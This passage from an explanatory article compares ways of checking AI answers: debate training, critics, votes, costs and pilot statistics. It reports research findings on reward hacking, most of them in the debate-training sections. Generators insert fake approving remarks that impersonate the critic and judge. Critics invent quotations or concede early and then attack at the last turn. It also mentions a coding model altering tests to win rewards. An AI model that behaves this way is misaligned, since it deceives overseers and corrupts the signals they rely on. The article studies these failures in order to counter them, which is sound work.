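3. A weaker judge, whose weights never change, reads the question, the solution and the critique. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
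4. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights to make highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely.

If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. None of these steps uses the correct answer.

### How judge hacking develops

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model in training exploits errors in its reward signal. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever wins more votes, and a confident tone may win votes more easily than better mathematics.

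Suppose a generator gets half its answers right, and adding "I have verified this result" makes the judge more likely to accept an answer.

| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 60% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Judge's Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The generator would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 79% to earn as much without the phrase. Training also rewards accuracy less once the generator uses the phrase, because a right answer is then only 35 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, down from 60.

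Adding judges may not solve this. In one experiment, Qwen3 models trained on GSM8K questions using their own judgements as rewards. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families made the same mistakes, and a strict panel of three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the first judge had accepted.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

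Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The questions came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, and were split evenly between training and testing. The judge could solve about 66% of the questions by itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

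In the baseline, the judge received the solution without a critique. Another run used the answer key as the reward, to estimate how well training could work with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test questions | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without debate | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

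(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

The percentage is sensitive to the peak of the single answer-key run. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak also overstates the certainty of the 2.1-point gain, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

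The results after the peak matter more. Without debate, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became less and less reliable. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would probably train the baseline for too long and end up well below 72.6%.

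#### What the generators learned

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. A generator trained without debate counted only the orders in which letter 9 comes first after lunch, and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. Including these cases gives 704.

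The solution also included invented remarks in which the critic could find no flaw and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

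The generator trained with debate didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one late example, its answer required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the equation had only one real solution at the claimed value, and the judge rejected the answer.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce hacking without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking. Having the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after that.

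#### Why hacking spreads to new questions

A model can overfit to its training questions and earn a lower reward on new ones. This gap in reward was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the answer key. Training on only a fifth of the questions widened the difference between the two gaps. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model might learn to exploit these weaknesses on a few questions and then do the same on many others.

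### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

To see whether debate could make up for a worse judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic helped. Letting the generator reply to the critique helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone.

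The arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator used capital letters in its rebuttals and accused the critic of dishonesty. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

In another test, the generator was prompted to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower, and the generator sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought its peak accuracy close to the usual level, with or without a critic, although accuracy again declined less with one. Kenton and colleagues think the generator learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

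They describe this as a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a tendency learned in earlier training. In a version with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead. It kept inventing errors throughout training, but the generator's accuracy still rose to about the usual peak.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. This kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The researchers expect critics to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

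The limit blocks empty rhetoric, but it may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. A mistake in a complicated proof, for example, could take 300 words to explain.

One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward didn't encourage this. The critic gets nothing if every vote goes to the generator, while a quibble about the wording of the question may win it a vote or two. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, regardless of the prompt. A critic trained this way is therefore a poor choice for checking a particular claim, even if it helped train a good generator.

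Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. One rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

#### The extra cost

Debate training took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable. Debate also needs more complicated software. Sharing weights between the two roles may let one interfere with the other, but using separate weights would double the memory needed.

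### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a similar design but a different result. In the latter, the generator's answers improved, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious criticisms and the judge became less reliable.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
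| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Questions | Contest problems with room to improve | Easier problems the model could mostly solve |
| Generator's reasoning | Long private reasoning | At most 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Judge during training | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more and more right answers |

In a version with four turns, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first message and then attack it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. With the weaker judge, accuracy after debate training fell between the accuracy from training without a critic and from training on the answer key. With a stronger judge, the methods reached similar accuracy. The comparison is uncertain because each set-up was run only once and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the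 baseline's.

Answers can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge has become so harsh that it accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator attempts a question eight times and gets it right four times, its average reward is 0.125. The training algorithm compares each attempt with that average. Right answers score 0.075 above it on average and wrong ones 0.075 below, so training still favours right answers. The signal becomes useless only when the judge is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers, and harmful when it is more likely to accept wrong ones.

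Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the questions and models. Wells's team had to restrict Qwen3's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because it could already solve most of the problems. The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation, since Google DeepMind's own critics also came to dominate the game when they had no limit. No experiment has changed only one of these factors, so it is unclear which mattered most.

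### Earlier training on hidden texts

Before these experiments, researchers had trained debaters mainly on reading comprehension. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used stories from QuALITY that the judge couldn't read. They assigned one debater the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

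At each turn, a program sampled two speeches for the same side and estimated how confident each would make the judge. Training then made the speech with the higher estimate more likely. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over this training. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% less. The debaters' success also transferred better than the consultant's to an untrained judge, GPT-4o. This suggests that the debaters had learned to give better evidence, while the consultant had partly learned what persuaded one particular judge.

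Refutation seems to have contributed little. When the judge read two consultants arguing for opposite answers, neither having seen the other's speeches, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate. Its accuracy with a single consultant was 68%, so most of debate's advantage came from reading both sides. But Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy when models were assigned answers to defend, so their experiment doesn't show whether a generator would learn to choose better answers.

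### Whether the critic has to be trained

If the judge does better because it reads an objection, an ordinary prompted critic might be enough. In 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting among many samples instead of changing the model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read the arguments and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

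To imitate training the generator, the program draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If *N* solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest) to *N* (highest), the probability of choosing the solution at rank *k* is

(*k* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Increasing *n* therefore optimizes the generator more strongly for the judge's score. The program can optimize the critic in the same way by selecting critiques that lower that score.

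The 28 questions included programming problems, ARC puzzles and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic improved accuracy overall and reduced judge hacking. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference beyond that, although the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. A follow-up comment reports that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one.

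Some selected critiques were less sound than they looked. In one programming problem about a random walk on a tree, the generator guessed a formula for the average number of moves needed to visit every node. For a walk that starts at a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the critique that completely convinced it gave the correct value as 4. The correct value is 5, because one move reaches the first neighbour, and each later attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average.

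In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten or twenty samples offers few chances to exploit a critic's weaknesses, while a long training run gives the generator time to learn them. A fixed critic might work at first and fail later, but nobody has tested this directly with the same models and questions.

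### The image game with a stronger baseline

In the 2018 digit experiment, Irving and colleagues compared debate with showing the judge random pixels. A 2026 repeat added consultancy, in which one program selects all the evidence. The repeat used three image collections, each in two versions, and the judge saw only 4 of 36 squares from each image.

With a fixed judge, stronger selection made consultancy less accurate on all six sets, by 3 to 23 percentage points, because the consultant found rare combinations of squares that misled the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly the same because the opponent could reveal squares that counteracted those combinations. With the strongest selection, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy.

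But debate was at most 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence each method produced, debate's clear advantage over consultancy disappeared. Consultancy and the best form of debate both reached about 94% on handwritten digits with a judge that also saw the claimed digit.

This suggests that the opponent mainly protected a judge that was easy to exploit. Google DeepMind's judge was also fixed, so debate might have helped less there if the judge had been able to learn during training. But the comparison is limited because the image debaters showed squares without explaining anything, and explanations may help a judge that can't work out an answer alone.

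### When rebuttals help

Experiments disagree about whether the generator should get to answer its critic.

| Experiment | Effect of further turns |
|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues, debate without training | No measurable effect |
| Arnesen and colleagues, hidden stories | No measurable effect |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | No advantage in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | More accurate answers and a more reliable judge |
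| Arcadia Alignment, programming problems and ARC puzzles | More accurate answers |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | Less accurate answers |

A rebuttal adds little when the judge can test an objection itself. A weaker judge may accept an objection that relies on an invented quotation until the generator points out that its solution contains no such line. On a programming problem, the generator can trace its code on the input that supposedly makes it fail. Both replies are easier for the judge to check than the original solution.

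Lean proofs are different because their validity can depend on the exact behaviour of a command or the exact form of a theorem in a software library. Arcadia's debaters couldn't run Lean, and the prompt forbade the generator from conceding, so a confident defence of a broken proof may look just like a defence of a sound one. The results fit this explanation: rebuttals made the generator more likely to win but its selected proofs less likely to be correct. Giving the generator more room to reason before writing the proof worked better than debate.

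As with self-revision, rebuttals improve accuracy only if they correct more verdicts than they spoil. Suppose a critic has persuaded the judge to reject 20 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. If rebuttals then persuade the judge to accept 12 of the right solutions and 5 of the wrong ones, seven more verdicts are correct. If the judge accepts 15 of the wrong ones instead of 5, three fewer verdicts are correct than before the rebuttals.

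Rebuttals could discourage critics from bluffing during training, even if they rarely change a verdict at the start. But if the judge already checks objections well, it makes sense to start with a single critique, which takes less compute than a debate with rebuttals.

### Letting a fact check decide

Developers can keep the opposing critic but replace the judge with a check that is less susceptible to persuasion. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write short biographies and a critic to name one claim in each that was likely to be wrong. An automated check against Wikipedia then rewarded the critic if the claim was wrong and the generator if it wasn't, so the critic gained nothing from forceful language.

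In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. Wu and colleagues also improved the correctness of code by having the critic propose tests. The method needs a reliable way to check each objection, but nobody has to list every possible fault in advance.

### Tasks without an answer key

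Debate training would be most useful for tasks that have no such check, such as writing research proposals, summarizing long documents, or giving advice that involves values. None of these experiments shows that it works there. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such tasks. Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate and failed even on questions with known answers.

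Mathematics may also be a misleading test. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published only a few months earlier. A critic can expose a real flaw in the reasoning and still lose, because the judge decides only whether the final answer is right. Elasky and colleagues plan to use problems with a marking scheme for each step, so that a valid criticism would count directly.

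For tasks with no clear answer, Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models and evaluating the results with a stronger judge not used in training. This would reveal some judge hacking, but the stronger judge might share the smaller judge's weaknesses, so experts would still need to check a sample of the answers.

They also hope that more accurate rewards will prevent wider misbehaviour. For example, a coding model that earns rewards by altering its tests might learn to ignore its users' intentions in other situations. Their experiment measured only mathematical accuracy and the judge's reliability, so it does not show whether debate training would make a model more honest elsewhere.

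## Choosing a method and testing it before relying on it

Most people who need a claim checked can't retrain a model, so constitutional AI and debate training affect them mainly through the model they choose. They can set up most of the other methods with prompts. The call counts in the table include the call that writes the answer.

| Method | What happens | Model calls per answer | Training cost | What the verdict rests on | Best-supported use |
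|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | The model criticises and rewrites its own answer | 3 | None | The same model's judgement | Answers the model can check from the text alone |
| Fresh review | A new session or another model looks for faults | 2, or 3 with a revision | None | The reviewer's knowledge | Listing possible faults for a person to confirm |
| Majority vote | A program picks the commonest of several answers | 1 per sample | None | How often the model repeats an answer | Mathematics and other questions with short answers |
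| Claim-by-claim search | The model looks up each claim and corrects the answer | 3, plus 1 per claim | None | The sources and the model's reading of them | Names, dates and figures |
| Consensus debate | Models read each other's answers, then vote | Models × rounds | None | Agreement between models | Disputes in which a good reason is easy to recognise |
| Critique and judge | A critic objects and a judge decides | 3 | None | The judge's check of the objection | Code and puzzles, if the critic is better than the judge |
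| Trained critic | A person reviews the critic's findings | 2, plus the person's time | High | The person's confirmation | Code review |
| Constitutional AI | Training rewards answers that fit written principles | 1 | High | A model's judgements during training | Reducing harmful answers |
| Debate training | Training rewards answers that survive a critic | 1 | Very high | A weaker judge's verdicts during training | Contest mathematics, so far only in experiments |

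### What a check costs

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), so

price = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + search fees.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A thousand web searches cost $10.

Suppose a 200-token question gets a 500-token answer with ten factual claims. A critique, a judge's verdict and the list of claims each take 300 tokens. For each claim, the model runs one search, reads two web pages of 2,500 tokens each, and writes 100 tokens.

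| | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked answer | 1 | 200 | 500 | $5.40 |
| Answer, critique, judge | 3 | 1,900 | 1,100 | $14.80 |
| Self-revision | 3 | 1,900 | 1,300 | $16.80 |
| Five-way majority vote | 5 | 1,000 | 2,500 | $27.00 |
| Three models, two rounds | 6 | 5,700 | 3,000 | $41.40 |
| Claim-by-claim search | 13 | 52,900 | 2,300 | $228.80 |

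In self-revision, the model reads 200 tokens to answer, 700 to criticise the answer and 1,000 to rewrite it. The search check costs far more because the model reads twenty web pages. Using the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 to read the pages would cut the price to about $124, most of which is search fees.

Private reasoning can raise these costs a lot, because providers charge for it as output. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens in each call, the five-way vote costs $127 per 1,000 answers instead of $27. Anthropic halves its token prices for work that can wait.

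All of this is cheap compared with human time. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on an answer costs $5, about 22 times as much as the search check. In many settings, the largest expense will therefore be paying people to review a method's false alarms.

#### Re-reading the transcript

The cost of a debate grows faster than the number of rounds, because each model re-reads everything written so far. From the token accounting of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, it follows that *n* models debating for *T* rounds read

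*n* × *T* × (question length) + *n*² × (message length) × *T*(*T* − 1) / 2

tokens. With three models, that is 5,700 tokens for two rounds, 15,300 for three and 29,400 for four. The tokens they write only double between two rounds and four, from 3,000 to 6,000, and the price rises from $41.40 to $118.80 per 1,000 answers. Caching can remove much of the increase, since rereading stored text costs a twentieth of the normal input price on Sonnet 5.5.

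This count includes the first answers as round one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts rounds only after the first answers, so "three models, two rounds" takes nine calls there.

### Comparing methods at the same budget

A method that makes six calls should beat a single call, even if the method adds nothing, because more attempts usually raise accuracy. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) made this point and found that majority vote was a strong competitor when budgets were comparable.

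Mirzaei tested it with three small Qwen2.5 models on two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the model with 3 billion parameters scored 83.3% with one answer, 86.7% with debate, and 89.0% with a majority vote that generated as many tokens as the debate. Across 36 comparisons of this kind, no method did significantly better than the vote. Methods did significantly worse in ten comparisons, all of which involved a model assessing or rewriting its own work.

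In the cleanest of these tests, the model wrote eight answers and then chose the one it judged best. Taking the most common of the same eight answers was more accurate by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the largest, with 7 billion weights, the difference was 1 to 2 points and could be due to chance. Much larger models may well do better by choosing an answer than by taking the most common one, but a user can test this with little extra computation because both methods start from the same answers.

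Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine studies of multi-model systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but lost the advantage in 53 of them when the baseline was a set of sampled answers. Most of those 53 gains over a single answer had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion of advantages that disappear may be lower in the field as a whole.

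Whether two budgets are equal depends on the measure. The two-round debate in the price table uses as many output tokens as 6 separate answers, costs as much as 7.7, and uses as many input and output tokens combined as 12.4. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule avoids having to choose a measure. Showing that a method helps requires comparing it with a baseline that used at least as much of every resource, which here means a vote over 13 answers. Showing that it doesn't help requires only a baseline that used no more of any resource, so a vote over six answers that matches the debate is enough.

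Besides majority vote, a single model with a better prompt is a useful baseline. Bertalanič and Fortuna also told a single model to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 66.7% with this prompt, using 619 tokens, while ten copies debating reached 60.7% using 17,401. On mathematics, the same prompt lowered Ministral's accuracy from 24.7% to 18.7%. Trying a better first prompt takes very little effort, but it needs testing too because it can lower accuracy.

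### A pilot test

A pilot compares two methods on the same cases, for example a vote and a debate, or a first answer and its revision.

1. Draw cases at random from the work the method will do. A collection of memorable failures would overstate the benefit, because it contains few right answers to spoil.
2. Establish the right answer to each case before looking at either method's output.
3. Fix the prompts, the models and the number of rounds. Anyone who tunes them on these cases needs fresh cases for the final test.
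4. Run both methods on every case and record the calls, tokens and price.
5. Count the recoveries, *b*, where only the new method is right, and the harmful changes, *c*, where only the old one is.
6. Test whether the difference between *b* and *c* could be due to chance.

For *N* cases, the gain in accuracy is (*b* − *c*) / *N*. McNemar's test, used earlier for people's verdicts before and after a debate, gives

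*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

If the two methods were equally good, *z* would be beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a pilot of 400 cases finds 40 recoveries and 20 harmful changes. The gain is 20 / 400, or 5 points, and *z* is 20 / √60, or about 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.01). The true gain could still be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. A pilot of 120 cases with 12 recoveries and 6 harmful changes has the same 5-point gain, but *z* is only 6 / √18, or 1.4. The plausible range runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, which is too wide for a firm conclusion.

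When there are few changes, the mid-*p* test is safer than the formula for *z*. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios, and the mid-*p* version never raised false alarms more often than it should. The "exact" version that many programs offer was too cautious. For 12 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the mid-*p* value is 0.17 and the exact value is 0.24.

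#### How many cases

The number of cases depends on the gain worth detecting and on how often exactly one of the two methods is right. If *d* is that share and *g* is the gain, an approximation from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) rearranges to

*N* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

| Cases where exactly one method is right | Cases needed for a 5-point gain | Cases needed for a 2-point gain |
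|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 1,960 |
| 15% | 470 | 2,940 |
| 30% | 940 | 5,890 |

The 400-case pilot had 15%, so it was slightly too small by this standard. If the true gain is 5 points, a repeat would reach significance only about 73% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example near the bottom row, where telling 60% accuracy from 65% takes 1,028 questions.

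Testing several methods raises the risk that one looks good by luck. Mirzaei used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A simpler remedy is to test the best-scoring method again on new cases.

#### Whether the gain is worth having

Dividing the extra cost by the number of additional right answers gives the cost of each one. If self-revision achieved the 5-point gain, it would produce 50 more right answers per 1,000 for an extra $11.40, or about 23 cents each. With claim-by-claim search, the same gain would cost about $4.50 per additional right answer.

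That calculation treats a recovery and a harmful change as equally important. If making a right answer wrong does twice as much damage as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, 40 recoveries and 20 harmful changes cancel out. If 300 of the 400 answers were right at first, the recovery rate is 40% and the harm rate is 6.7%. The break-even formula then implies that the method would lower accuracy on work where more than about 86% of first answers are right.

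### When nobody has the right answers

#### Planted errors

Someone without an answer key can insert errors into sound text and count how many the method finds, though these errors may be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review hardware designs written in Verilog, using real bugs from code-writing models and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, so it can be easier to spot than a model's own bug, which sits in code that looks right throughout.

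Test results also depend on the kind of error planted. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions in documents but only 6 of 12 statements altered to mean the opposite. Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting bugs that contractors had inserted for CriticGPT than bugs that a reviewer had noticed in ordinary work.

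A middle option is to collect real model errors under conditions that produce many of them, such as questions about obscure people. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for false statements by models, calls these errors semi-natural. None of these collections shows how common errors are in ordinary use, so they can't be used to determine the precision a user will see.

#### Expert samples

An expert can label a random sample of real outputs. The sample has to include answers that passed the check, because labelling only the flagged ones measures precision but not how many errors the check missed. Even if an expert finds no errors in 60 passed answers, up to about 5% of such answers could still be wrong (the approximate 95% upper confidence limit is three divided by the sample size). The expert may also miss the same subtle errors as the method, so two experts should label some cases independently.

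A model can label the rest if the expert's sample shows how often it errs. Following the approach in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), let *t* be the share of right answers the model accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

share really right = (share accepted − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If the model accepts 80% of all answers, with *t* at 95% and *f* at 30%, about 77% are right.

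*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for two methods, since the model may misjudge their answers at different rates. Suppose 70% of answers are right under both methods, but the model accepts 30% of wrong plain answers and 40% of wrong debated answers because the debated ones sound more convincing. Debate would then wrongly appear 3 points better. The expert therefore has to label a sample of answers from each method.

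### Paying for a heavier check only on some cases

Routing means running a light check on everything and a heavier one only where it seems likely to help. Selective revision, which predicts whether a second look will help, is one form. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) routed by confidence. Their models decided whether one statement in a student essay supported another, attacked it or did neither. Debating all 2,407 pairs improved 249 predictions and worsened 236, which is not a statistically significant difference (*z* = 0.6). Debating just the 14% on which the first model's confidence was lowest gave a macro-F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.561 for debating everything. The researchers appear to have chosen the confidence threshold on the test cases, so the advantage may shrink on new ones.

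In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, published in May 2026, researchers at Amazon Web Services tested a way to choose which questions to send to debate, based on disagreement among a model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 300 questions three times. Each question required several linked facts. Two copies of the model then debated every question, so the researchers could see where debate would have changed the result of a vote among the three answers.

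| The three sampled answers | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Disagreement predicted where debate was safe but not where it was useful. When all three answers differed, debate did almost no harm, yet 31 of the 47 questions it corrected were elsewhere. In 17 of those, all three samples had agreed on a wrong answer. (The abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but in 14 of them one sample differed.)

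The study's figures suggest a reason. Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers regardless of how much the three answers disagreed. But when all three differed, the vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 questions, so there were few right answers that debate could make wrong.

Debating only those 74 questions gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for debating everything and 40.3% for voting alone. For Ministral 3 8B, the same rule gave 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for voting. Neither gain over the best single method was significant, and perfect routing would have reached 56% and 58% respectively. The saving over debating everything is more certain. At the study's prices, 10,000 questions cost about $13 with voting and $32 with debate, so voting on all of them and debating a quarter would cost about $21.

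Asking the model about its own doubts did not find the missing cases. The researchers asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change it. It changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, including 66 right ones. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) found that a small Qwen model's estimates of whether its answers were true were slightly worse than chance at picking out the right ones. Larger models may do better, but a pilot should confirm this before anyone uses a model's stated confidence to route its answers.

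These signals miss confident errors, so it makes sense to also route claims by how much harm an error could cause. A team could have a search and a person check every claim about a drug dose, regardless of the model's confidence, along with a small random sample of the remaining claims. The team can use the random sample to estimate how many errors the routing rule misses.

### Rules for common situations

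When code or mathematics can be checked with tests, a simulation or a proof checker, that check should come first. For mathematics with a short final answer, a majority vote is the baseline that other methods should outperform. A model can then review the work for problems the tests missed, but anything it flags should be tested before anyone rewrites the code. Mahmud's 12 reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times.

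Having the reviewer write its reasons before its verdict is an easy improvement. Combined with an instruction to trace the design step by step, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Taking a majority of five verdicts from the same model didn't help, because the verdicts were nearly always the same. The generator should also require evidence for each criticism. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), a study of data cleaning, this cut the share of criticisms the generator accepted from 95% to 60%, and most of those it rejected were unfounded.

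For **factual prose with sources**, good methods are to search for evidence on each claim separately, or to supply the documents and require a quotation for every claim. A person should open the source for any claim that would do serious harm if wrong. Documents that fit in one prompt should not be divided among several models. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that debated after each received a different part of the evidence were right 18% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one copy with all the evidence.

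Voting can't settle matters of judgement, such as whether a policy is fair or an essay is good. A better approach is to write down the criteria, have a critic give the strongest objections, and let a person weigh them. Factual claims in the argument can go through the search check separately. A pilot can measure how closely a model's verdicts match those of several experts, but when the experts disagree, a mismatch isn't necessarily an error.

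**Answers beyond the reviewer's ability.** Users should break the answer into claims the reviewer can test, and use a critic only if it passes the critic-judge check on similar problems with known answers. They should score the reviewer separately on the cases where the model was wrong. If no such test is possible, they should treat the answer as unchecked, even when every model approves it, and base only reversible decisions on it.
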